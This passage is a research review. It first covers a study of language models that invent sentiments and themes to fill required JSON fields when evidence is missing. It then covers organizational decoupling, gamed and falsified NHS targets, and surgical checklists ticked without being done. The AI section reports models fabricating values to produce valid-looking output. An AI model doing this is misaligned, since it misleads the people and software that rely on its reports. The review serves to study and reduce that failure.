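The cause is also unclear for GPT-5.5, which might invent sentiments because of a reward for valid forms, training examples in which every field had a value, or training on abstention that used only prose. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* attributed an earlier model's reliable formatting both to constrained decoding and to training the model to understand complex forms. Usman's main test requested JSON in the prompt but didn't enforce it, so GPT-5.5 could have refused in prose, as Haiku did. That makes training a more likely explanation than constrained decoding, but doesn't show which part of the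 training is responsible. Researchers could test whether a format reward is responsible by training copies of one model with and without it and giving each copy this test.

### The cost of refusing

A refusal in prose is honest, but software that expects JSON can't parse it. Haiku's explanation is therefore malformed output, which may stop the whole process. Usman calls this the refusal tax. In the social media test, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both invented answers and broken output.

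OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, says that software can detect when a model refuses for safety reasons. That kind of detection doesn't cover a harmless form with missing information. On the support tickets, Opus partly solved this problem by returning valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. The JSON didn't match the requested form, but a developer could write software to recognize it.

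Telling the model not to guess is a less reliable solution. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment reduced invented answers in prose from 39% to 4%. Usman then tried the instruction with the form that had no escape values, running ten trials on each of six models. Four of them, including GPT-5.5, continued to invent answers. The instruction stopped one open model, Phi-4, from inventing anything, and Opus continued to avoid inventing answers.

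### How well the finding holds up

The samples in *PhantomFill* are small, but GPT-5.5 invented content in all 40 trials, which makes its true rate very likely above 91%. Its true rate in prose is very likely below 13%. A more serious objection is that the test may count reasonable inferences as inventions. Thousands of likes are some evidence of approval, and a third call about the same problem is some evidence of frustration. Such inferences could explain some of the sentiment answers, but not a list of themes from unseen replies.

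Usman is also the only author and constructed all the inputs. Usman reached the commercial models through the companies' own command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. The work dates from July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. No other team appears to have repeated the test, but several have studied related questions.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reports the strongest contrary result. Three small open models answered factual questions from supplied passages. Constrained decoding forced them to reply in JSON, with one field set to either "answer" or "abstain". When the passages lacked the answer and the prompt told the models to abstain in that case, they answered at most 1% of the questions. Without that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answered fewer than 4%. In Usman's test, the same two models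 had never used an escape value for the main fields. A separate field for the decision to abstain may help, but the task also matters, because a question about a specific fact leaves less room for guessing than one about a crowd's mood.

The models in Setiawan's test were much worse at recognizing false evidence. After Setiawan changed one passage to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of the questions on average, even with the instruction to abstain. An escape value can help a model report missing evidence, but it can't help when the model doesn't notice that the evidence is wrong.

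Janghoon Lee's *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) found that constrained decoding can reduce correct abstention even when abstention is allowed. Small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None", and the prompt was the same with and without constrained decoding. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often they answered "None" when no tool was suitable.

| Model | English | Korean |
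|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −29.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −26.5 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −8.8 | +1.5 |

When a suitable tool was available, constrained decoding made every model better at choosing it. The constraint seems to have made the models more likely to name a tool in general.

This appears to conflict with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues because the two count abstentions differently. Suppose that no tool is suitable and a model has a 60% chance of starting an explanation that ends in "None", a 25% chance of naming a tool, and a 15% chance of writing "None" immediately. Without constraints, it abstains 75% of the time. Constrained decoding blocks the explanation, so the model either names a tool or writes "None", in the same 25:15 ratio, and abstains only 37.5% of the time. Abstention therefore rises from 15% to 37.5% if only answers in the required format count, as in the proof,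 but falls from 75% to 37.5% if the explanations also count, as in Lee's scoring.

Some models rarely use an escape option even in an ordinary multiple-choice test. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) gave models medical questions with the correct answer missing and "insufficient information" as an option. GPT-4o did best, but chose that option only 38% of the time. The test had no prose version for comparison, so it can't show whether the multiple-choice format contributed.

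Format seems to matter less when the necessary information is available. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* gave a travel agent program real flight data and had it present the results in ordinary text or in one of two structured formats. Overall accuracy was about the same for all three.

### Designing forms with room for missing information

Valid output can still contain wrong values. In one subject area of *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well models turn documents into JSON, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed the content test. OpenAI promises in its guide that a model won't omit a required field or choose an option outside the permitted list, but the model can still choose a permitted option without any evidence.

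Some systems make this problem more likely by requiring every field. OpenAI's strict format allowed no optional fields when it was introduced, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs*. An answer on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema*, suggests allowing an explicit empty value, so that the field is always present but the model doesn't have to invent something to put in it. *Optional Fields*, from the documentation of dottxt, a company that makes constrained decoding software, recommends requiring only the fields that an application can't work without.

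A default value can be worse than an empty field. *SO-Bench* (2025) tests how well models extract information from images. When a required field has no available value and the form specifies no default, its prompt tells models to enter a hash mark in a text field or the first permitted option in a field with a fixed list. Software can recognize the hash mark as a placeholder, but it cannot distinguish the first option from a real answer.

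Usman recommends adding an escape value, such as "insufficient evidence", to every required field with fixed options. This takes little effort and worked for GPT-5.5, but most of the open models still invented answers, so developers need to test whether their model uses it. The test should include both cases where the information is missing and cases where it is present, because a model that always enters "insufficient evidence" would pass if every question were unanswerable.

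## Why organizations comply on paper: theory, certificates and targets

Many organizations keep safety rules that nobody enforces and strategic plans that nobody reads. Sociologists explain this mainly by the fact that outsiders often reward an organization for having the right paperwork, whatever happens inside it. Field studies support part of this explanation. They also suggest that pressure to meet a measured target can produce both falsified records and real improvement, as it seems to have done in English ambulance services.

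### Rules that earn legitimacy

Later research on this problem builds on *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Meyer and Rowan proposed that organizations adopt charts, rules and procedures partly because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as the proper way to operate. They call such expectations myths. A myth in this sense may be true, but people accept it without checking whether it improves the work. Theories of the time explained formal structures as efficient ways to coordinate work, but field researchers kept finding that employees broke the rules and that many decisions had no effect on the work.

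An organization that conforms gains legitimacy, and with it funding, trust and protection from blame. For example, No Smoking signs help a company avoid charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. An economic analysis of a plan can reassure investors even if nobody reads it, and if the plan fails, managers can cite the analysis as proof that they acted prudently.

Conforming also causes problems, because a general rule often fits a particular case badly and rules from different sources can conflict. A curriculum that the government requires may not suit the students in the room. A school loses support if it refuses to teach the curriculum and discredits itself if it openly admits that the curriculum doesn't work. An organization can avoid this choice by decoupling, which means keeping the official structure while letting daily work vary as circumstances require. Managers make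 this possible by leaving the work to professionals, setting vague goals and not collecting data on results. According to Meyer and Rowan, hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates.

Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often help organizations comply on paper by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because this keeps relations more stable than inspection would. They could look further, unlike the program that assigns a format reward, which usually can't check anything beyond the form.

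Meyer and Rowan don't regard decoupling as fraud. Committed staff often solve practical problems informally, behind the official structure. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall. They predict that decoupling will be most common where results are hard to judge. A high school graduate, for example, is harder to inspect or legally discredit than a car. They suggest ways to test their claims but report no test of their own.

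In *Explaining institutional decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac later followed large US corporations over six years. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, these firms were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and one accepted way was to announce a share buyback program. Some firms bought the shares, while others left the program largely symbolic.

### Plans nobody uses and plans nobody can evaluate

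Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. One is a gap between policy and practice, as when a charity writes a strategic plan and leaves it on a shelf. The other is a gap between means and ends, in which an organization carries out its policy faithfully but gets no closer to its goal. For example, a charity might hold a planning retreat every year and follow the plan, yet serve its clients no better.

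Bromley and Powell think the gap between means and ends is more common today and more consequential, because demands for accountability push organizations to do what their policies say. When nobody can tell whether a practice works, Bromley and Powell expect monitoring it to make internal structures more complex, cause constant reform and divert resources from the main goal.

A certificate can hide a gap between a firm's procedures and its practice, or between its practice and its results. ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the international standards for quality and environmental management, set requirements for how a firm manages its work, not for how good its products must be or how much it may pollute. A certified firm might update its procedures only when an auditor is due, or it might follow them every day and still produce as many defects as before. Closing the first gap can widen the second.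 To make sure firms comply, a certifier needs concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives, but uniform rules may not suit local conditions, and strict enforcement leaves firms less freedom to adapt the rules.

Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both gaps by interviewing the leaders of 200 randomly sampled charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing one, and 80 of the interviews gave enough detail to analyze. Twenty-four of these charities had a plan that did not affect daily work. One director called the result of a planning exercise "just fantasies", because the group couldn't afford to hire the people it needed. In 49, planning had become a regular part of the work.

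| | Plan not carried out (24) | Planning part of routine (49) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned to meet a specific need, often funding | 88% | 90% |
| Saw planning as a normal part of management | 4% | 22% |
| Involved people beyond the director and board | 67% | 90% |
| Planned at regular intervals | 38% | 69% |
| Had a leader who had served two years or less | 50% | 31% |

The study is better evidence of a gap between policy and practice than of a gap between means and ends. Bromley and colleagues call the 49 cases "symbolic implementation" because the leaders could not know for certain whether planning helped. The study did not measure how well the charities served anyone, so it does not show that planning failed to help. The classification also involved judgment. In a check on a fifth of the sample, two of the researchers agreed 74% of the time on how a charity had used its plan.

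The infertility support group whose director spoke of fantasies had not set out to deceive anyone. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, also found unintended gaps between policy and practice, based on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure separated the two in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without direction from the whole firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended.

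### Work reorganized for the auditor

An organization can also change its work so that outsiders can check it. In *The Audit Society* (1999), Power traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. According to a London School of Economics summary of this research, governments had moved from running services directly to relying on regulators and on organizations' own internal controls. Organizations introduced numerical performance measures to make themselves auditable. Power argues that audits impose their own values in this way and often have unintended harmful effects.

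In Meyer and Rowan's account, the official structure mainly protects daily work from inspection. Bromley and colleagues note that Power describes organizations setting up audit committees and internal audit officers to deal with outside auditors, which can leave everyone else's work undisturbed. But they add that the values behind an audit can also spread to the staff, who then supply the required information even when doing so has nothing to do with performance or undermines it.

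In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, the anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026) recall from their own experience that British schools, universities and charities had to create paper trails, records and minutes for external auditors. They felt constant pressure to focus on what the auditors measured, such as productivity and efficiency savings, rather than on teaching, research and the care of students. Their account makes it plausible that audits shift attention in this way, but it doesn't show how much teaching or research suffered.

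Criticism has not stopped the spread of auditing. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* tries to explain why by looking at the routine work of producing an audit trail. According to its model, this work shapes people's dispositions as well as producing records. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power presents the model as an answer to critics of the original theory and a guide for future studies, so it is still closer to a research program than a tested result.

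### The eight-minute ambulance target

English health targets provide much stronger evidence, because researchers can check what trusts reported against other records. A trust is an organization within the National Health Service (NHS), such as a hospital or a regional ambulance service. From 2001 to 2005, the government gave trusts annual ratings of zero to three stars, based on a few key targets and a longer list of lesser ones. It published the results, and newspapers named the worst performers. In the first year, 12 hospitals got no stars and six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

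Ambulance trusts entered the system in 2002. Their most demanding key target was to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) counted how many of the trusts (32 in the first year and 31 afterwards) met this and other standards.

| Standard | Role in the ratings | 2000–01 (before ratings) | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
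|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Lesser target, dropped in 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

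Trusts improved most on the standard that was hardest to meet and most important for their rating. The fall in performance on other emergency calls fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which strong incentives for one task can draw effort away from another. It is only weak evidence for the model, because the number of trusts meeting the standard for those calls first rose from 13 to 18, and demand or staffing may also have changed.

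Wales had the same eight-minute target from 1999 but no star ratings. The Welsh service missed the target, so the government lowered the share of calls that had to meet it to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. Different definitions of a life-threatening call don't seem to explain the contrast with England. Auditors examined 471,000 Welsh calls and found that English rules would have put only 0.6% more of them in the life-threatening category.

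However, some of the English improvement was false. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, a health regulator, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls unevenly as times get longer, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes. This strongly implies that someone had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to put them below the limit.

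These corrections probably don't account for all of the improvement. About a third of the 31 trusts, or roughly ten, showed this sign of altered times. Even if all ten were among the 17 that met the target in 2002–03, about seven others met it too, compared with three trusts in total before the ratings began. Still, trusts had other ways to improve the figures. The rules left it unclear when the clock should start, and the share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Bevan and Hood also report strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where a crew could reach more people in eight minutes.

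A trust could also meet the target with accurate records and still waste ambulances. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes how services later sent several vehicles to the same call to ensure that one arrived in time. As a result, dispatchers cancelled one in four vehicles before they arrived. Some patients with less urgent problems, which had no target, waited several hours. This is a gap between means and ends, because the crews did what the rule required at the expense of the service as a whole.

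### Hospital waiting times

Hospitals had to treat, admit or discharge emergency patients within four hours. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using emergency departments. But Bevan and Hood list several ways in which hospitals met this and related targets:

- They brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period in which the government measured performance.
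- They kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- They put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, because a separate target limited the time a patient could wait for a bed.

Patient surveys are a useful check on the official figures because hospitals did not control the answers. In 2002–03, official figures showed that 139 of 158 hospital trusts had seen 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they were seen that quickly. By 2004–05, the official figure had reached 96% and the survey figure 77%. The gap of about 20 points suggests the official figures were too favorable, although patients may misremember how long they waited or count the time differently. The eight-point rise in the survey figure suggests waits did get shorter.

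Targets for planned treatment produced a similar mixture. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. But the National Audit Office found that nine English trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Another auditor spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors in 19 and deliberate misreporting in three.

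The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report happened even though the figures were accurate. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The star ratings were also a poor guide to care in general. Another research team found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

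Nobody systematically checked the figures that trusts reported about themselves. Bevan and Hood therefore conclude that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that no one knows how far they were genuine. The figures alone do not show whether an organization that met a target performed well throughout, neglected unmeasured work, acted in ways that defeated the target's purpose, or reported false data. Moya and colleagues showed that the training records of language models have the same limitation.

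### The case that targets improved services

Bevan was more positive about targets in later work. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Bevan answers no, arguing that targets brought real improvements in care. Bevan and Hamblin go further and accept some gaming as unavoidable in any effective system, because if a measure gives nobody a reason to cheat, managers probably don't take it seriously enough to improve either. They conclude that governments should keep up the pressure and build in checks against gaming from the start.

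According to an LSE summary of Bevan's research, targets with penalties can work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate, but they may fail when they measure only a proxy, as in policing. The condition is sensible, but the summary cites ambulance response times as a measure that meets it, which is hard to reconcile with evidence that a third of trusts altered theirs. A better reason for optimism is that a fast response is valuable in itself. The government estimated that meeting the eight-minute target could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 having heart attacks. That was a forecast, though, and response time is still a proxy for survival.

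Measuring survival directly doesn't remove the problem. New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery in 1989, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Bevan and Hamblin cite one study reporting that the state had the lowest adjusted rate in the country by 1992, and another finding that such reports give surgeons a reason to turn away difficult cases.

### When compliance for show becomes real

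An organization that adopts a rule only to satisfy outsiders may later start using it. Meyer and Rowan suggest this can happen because public displays of commitment lead staff to work harder to make things succeed in practice. Bromley and colleagues suggest it can also happen because demands for planning bring in managers who believe in planning and are less likely to leave a plan unused. One dance company had no interest in planning until it applied for a federal arts grant. After winning the grant, it carried out strategic planning for the first time.

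The table of charities gives this idea some support. Almost the same share in both groups, 88% and 90%, had planned partly to meet a specific need such as funding, so planning for money did not necessarily mean that a plan went unused. The groups differed more in who took part and whether planning happened regularly, which suggests that a funder who wants real planning should consider how a charity makes its plan as well as whether it has one. But the researchers interviewed each leader only once, and leaders often gave several motives. Wide participation may have made planning routine, or charities that took planning seriously may have invited more people. To show an empty practice becoming a real one, a study would have to follow the same organizations for years.

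Such a change also closes only the gap between policy and practice. A charity's staff can come to believe in a planning process that helps no one, and they may find it harder to drop a habit they value for its own sake than a document they ignore.

### Comparing adopters with everyone else

Organizations that adopt a practice often already differ from those that don't. The Bay Area charities with strategic plans were larger than those without, had more paid staff and more varied funding, and more often had leaders with management training. If they also served their clients better, these differences alone might explain it.

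Certificates have the same problem, because a firm that can afford ISO 9001 certification may already be well run. Researchers could compare certified firms that use the system every day with certified firms that bring it out only for the auditor. But the two groups may still differ in management, because good managers are probably more likely both to use the system and to get good results without it. Measuring each firm before and after certification, alongside similar firms that never sought it, would be more convincing. Even then, a firm might apply for a certificate just when it is improving for other reasons.

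The English star ratings largely avoid this kind of selection, because neither English nor Welsh trusts could choose whether to be rated. But England and Wales also differed in other ways. Bevan and Hamblin cite a comparison of five health systems that attributes England's shorter waits to large increases in funding and close management as well as to the targets. They also say more research is needed to separate the effect of public shame from that of the threat to managers' jobs.

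Research on hospitals in Wisconsin comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. Judith Hibbard and colleagues compared hospitals whose results were reported publicly, hospitals whose managers received a private report, and hospitals that received no report. The public report ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications, and local newspapers carried it. Hospitals in the public group made significantly greater efforts to improve than those in the other two groups. The public group did not gain or lose a significant share of patients, and managers of its poorly rated hospitals said they had acted to protect their hospital's reputation.

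## Surgical checklists: what was recorded, what was done and what it achieved

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008, and hospitals around the world have adopted versions of it. Its 19 items fall into three stages: a sign-in before anesthesia, a time-out before the first incision, and a sign-out at the end of the operation. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics, and others require the team to talk, for example by introducing themselves. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) explains that the team should go through the items aloud so that everyone in the room knows which safety steps are complete.

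A tick on the form is evidence of adherence, meaning that someone did the item or at least marked it as done. Fidelity means that the team did it in a way that makes it useful, at the right time and with everyone listening. Researchers who watch or record operations usually find much less fidelity than the forms suggest.

### Records compared with video

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of what was recorded with what was done. It covers 45 gynecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital in 2021. A nurse ticked items on the hospital's 28-item version of the checklist on a computer, while cameras and microphones recorded the room. The researchers counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right stage. On average, the nurses had ticked 89% of the items, but the videos confirmed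 only 47%.

| Item | Ticked in the record | Said aloud at the right stage |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at time-out | 100% | 100% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Anesthesia team's expected problems | 89% | 22% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Check of the pulse oximeter | 80% | 2% |
| Patient's position | 96% | 0% |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 100% | 42% |

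The last row covers only operations with a sign-out. The records listed 42 such operations and the videos showed 36, so at least six recorded sign-outs did not take place when they should have.

Staff did some of the ticked checks silently or early, however, so the nurses invented fewer than half of their ticks. Staff had checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but hadn't said so. When they discussed the patient's position, it was usually before anesthesia instead of at the time-out. They counted the instruments and sponges in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound. An early count gives less protection because a sponge could go missing afterwards, but the tick isn't simply false. Introductions and warnings about blood loss, however, are meant to inform the rest of the team, so the team did not do them if nobody spoke.

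At sign-in, the nurse ticked nearly every item in 31 operations. In the other 14, the nurse left most of the anesthesia items blank and never ticked the risk of blood loss. Some nurses may have ticked only what they had witnessed while others filled in the whole list, but Møller and colleagues did not investigate this.

*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same gap in 212 operations on blood vessels at a Belgian hospital. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but videos showed that they completed 46.8%. The main exception was the patient's name, for which the reported and observed rates differed little. Teams with more experienced surgeons were less likely to hold a time-out at all. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on this work, points out that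 in an ordinary hospital audit the person who reports compliance is also a member of the team and may be under pressure to report a good result.

### Why the percentages can't be pooled

Other researchers have found both larger and smaller gaps. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, report that patient notes at their Australian hospital showed 100% compliance, while observers in the operating rooms found 3.5%. Salgado, Barber and Danic (2019), in *Objective Assessment of Checklist Fidelity Using Digital Audio Recording*, used audio recordings at an American hospital and found that staff carried out the checklist precisely in 73.6% of cases, whereas an earlier report had put compliance at 97.6%.

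For *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), Pickering, Robertson and colleagues sent observers to 294 operations in five UK hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% of operations and a sign-out in only 8.8%. They communicated all the required information in 54.9% of the attempted time-outs. The whole team was present in 77.4% and took an active part in 72.8%. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports that administrative audits had put use of the checklist at 95%.

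| Study | From records or reports | From observation | What the observed figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | 89% | 47% | Items said aloud at the right stage |
| Rennie and colleagues | 95.5% | 46.8% | Time-out items completed |
| Brown and colleagues | 100% | 3.5% | Compliance with the checklist |
| Salgado and colleagues | 97.6% | 73.6% | Precise execution of the checklist |
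| Pickering and colleagues | 95% | 54.9% | Attempted time-outs with all information communicated |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Some count items and others count whole operations, which alone can make a large difference. Suppose teams complete each of 19 items 84% of the time, and missing one item doesn't affect the others. An audit of items would report 84%, but the teams would complete the full list in only 0.84<sup>19</sup>, or 3.6%, of operations. A figure as low as 3.5% could therefore come from teams that skipped nearly everything or from teams that usually missed about three items.

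The results also depend on which operations are counted. Pickering and colleagues' figure of 54.9% excludes operations in which nobody attempted a time-out, and including them lowers it to 48%. Salgado and colleagues compared their recordings with an earlier rate, which may come from different operations, so the gap they found could partly reflect a change over time.

The definition of success also varies between records. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected documentation from 8,622 operations and counted a stage as applied if staff had completed at least one item in it. Average compliance was 91% by that definition and 81% when they excluded stages that hospitals had marked as only partially applied. The hospitals' checklists ranged from 18 to 50 items, so some teams had to do much more than others to complete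 one.

The direction of the gap is more consistent than its size. Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017), in *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*, also found that recorded completion (86%) was higher than observed completion (27%). But records don't always overstate what happened. At sign-in, the Danish teams confirmed the patient's identity in all 45 operations, but the nurses ticked this in only 39. At a Sudanese hospital described in *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), staff had documented team introductions in 22 of 101 operations before an improvement program. Hospitals whose records match their practice may also be less likely to publish that finding.

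### Boxes ticked in silence

Aveling and colleagues show how a checklist can be completed without the team discussing it. They spent 112 hours observing operations at two British hospitals and one in sub-Saharan Africa that they call Mbile, and interviewed 39 staff. At Mbile, a nurse filled in the checklist during an operation and put it on top of a cupboard, speaking only to one of the surgical residents. In another operation, the nurse ticked the box for a correctly labelled specimen while the specimen was still inside the patient. Teams at Mbile never introduced themselves, but the nurses always ticked the box for introductions. They also always recorded that someone had marked the surgical site, although the hospital had no surgical markers.

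This is an extreme case of decoupling, the gap between official rules and daily practice. Aveling and colleagues attribute the misleading records to a workplace with little transparency or accountability, where staff felt the checklist put them at legal and professional risk. A completed form presumably seemed safer than a blank one. Pressure from auditors doesn't explain the records, because nobody at Mbile monitored the checklist, and a nurse said that leaving it blank had no consequences. Many of the nurses were young women working under older male surgeons, and challenging a surgeon could harm their careers. They could tick the boxes on their own even though they couldn't make the team stop and talk.

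The presence of an observer led staff at Mbile to use the checklist more often, but not to fill it in more completely. They used it in few operations at first and in all of them by the last two days of the fieldwork.

In the British hospitals, staff did the checks aloud in every operation the researchers watched. Managers audited use of the checklist and could discipline anyone who refused, and senior colleagues supported staff who met resistance. But staff didn't always use the checklist as intended. During one time-out, two team members went on preparing equipment and talking, and answered only when someone called on them. In another operation, the anesthetist remembered the sign-out only after the surgeon had left the room. The hospitals' audits generally missed such problems because they didn't record how staff used the checklist.

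Biffl and colleagues found a similar mixture in ten Colorado hospitals, where members of the operating room staff discreetly observed 854 operations. Teams confirmed the correct patient and procedure in at least 95% of cases, but discussed expected blood loss in 19% and the anesthesiologist's concerns in 39%. The observers reported that physicians participated actively in only 71% of cases. Many hospitals already confirmed patients' identities routinely before the checklist, so high scores on that item are weak evidence of what the checklist added.

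### Fidelity, adherence and delays

If fidelity matters, operations should go better when staff perform the checks with higher fidelity than when they merely complete the items. Anderson, Bartz-Kurycki and colleagues (2018) looked for this difference in *Decreasing intraoperative delays with meaningful use of the surgical safety checklist*. Trained observers scored the checks before the incision in 591 operations between 2014 and 2016, and recorded delays during the operation due to equipment, staff errors or medication.

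| | Operations with a delay (110) | Operations without a delay (481) |
|---|---|---|
| Average adherence | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Average fidelity | 77.1% | 80.5% |

Adherence was almost the same in both groups, and the small difference could easily be chance (P = 0.36). The difference in fidelity was statistically significant (P = 0.03). A connection between fidelity and delays is plausible because missing equipment was involved in half of the delays, and a real discussion before the incision gives someone a chance to notice that a tool isn't there.

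Still, a difference of 3.4 percentage points is less than one item on a list of 20, and the standard deviation of fidelity among the operations with delays was about 15 points. Adherence also could not differ much, because nearly every team scored close to 100%. Anderson and colleagues conclude that fidelity seems to reduce delays, but a difficult operation could cause both a hurried checklist and a delay. Their results are a good reason to measure fidelity as well as adherence, but weaker evidence that improving fidelity would prevent delays, and they don't show whether it would prevent injuries or deaths.

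### Three studies of deaths and complications

The checklist spread quickly because of its first international test, which Haynes and colleagues published in 2009 as *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. The systematic review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that the test included about 7,800 patients, and that deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third.

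A comparison of this kind can't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes at the same hospitals. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were collecting data. Biffl and colleagues note that five of the eight hospitals had no significant improvement. They also note that the rates of death and complications before the checklist were higher than those reported in American hospitals; a hospital with fewer avoidable complications has less to gain from a checklist.

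A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues, published in 2015 as *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, had a stronger design. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals adopted the checklist one after another, in random order, so the researchers could compare operations with and without it during the same period. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but not by a statistically significant amount. The random order makes it much less likely that a general improvement in care explains the fall in complications. But the trial covered only two hospitals, and staff knew when they were using the checklist.

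The largest of the three studies, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014), covered about 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals. It compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted the checklist with a three-month period after. Ontario had made the checklist mandatory, and hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation. According to the systematic review, deaths and complications each fell by only about 0.05 percentage points. The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths.

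### The dispute over Ontario

Many surgeons and safety researchers blamed the way Ontario introduced the checklist. According to Møller and colleagues, they objected that hospitals reported their own checklist use, that staff received educational material but no formal training, and that most hospitals used the WHO's version without adapting it. Three months may also have been too short for staff to change their habits. The physician Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that ticking the boxes is not enough because the checklist depends on the team's behavior and culture. Urbach and colleagues also raised poor compliance as a possible explanation.

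Later interviews give this some support. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists and found that teams reviewed the checklist inconsistently and that staff often wrongly documented it as complete. The comparisons of records with observation also make Ontario's near-perfect figures hard to believe.

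But low fidelity in Ontario would explain the disagreement only if fidelity was higher in the studies that found a benefit. Aveling and colleagues point out that the first international study did not describe how hospitals put the checklist into practice. A Dutch study that Biffl and colleagues cite found lower mortality after the checklist was introduced, even though teams fully completed it in just 39% of operations. Imperfect use may still help, or something else may have lowered mortality. Without controlled studies that link compliance to outcomes, Biffl and colleagues consider it just as likely that the positive results came from staff being on their best behavior or from other unknown factors.

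The studies may also have measured different effects. The Norwegian trial tested the checklist in two hospitals that had agreed to study it, while Ontario's results show what happened when a government required it everywhere. If mandates usually lead to low fidelity, Ontario's result is a fair estimate of a mandate's effect, even if the checklist would save lives when teams use it well. The early fall in complications in Norway is good evidence that the checklist can help, but there is much weaker evidence that requiring hospitals to report its use will help.

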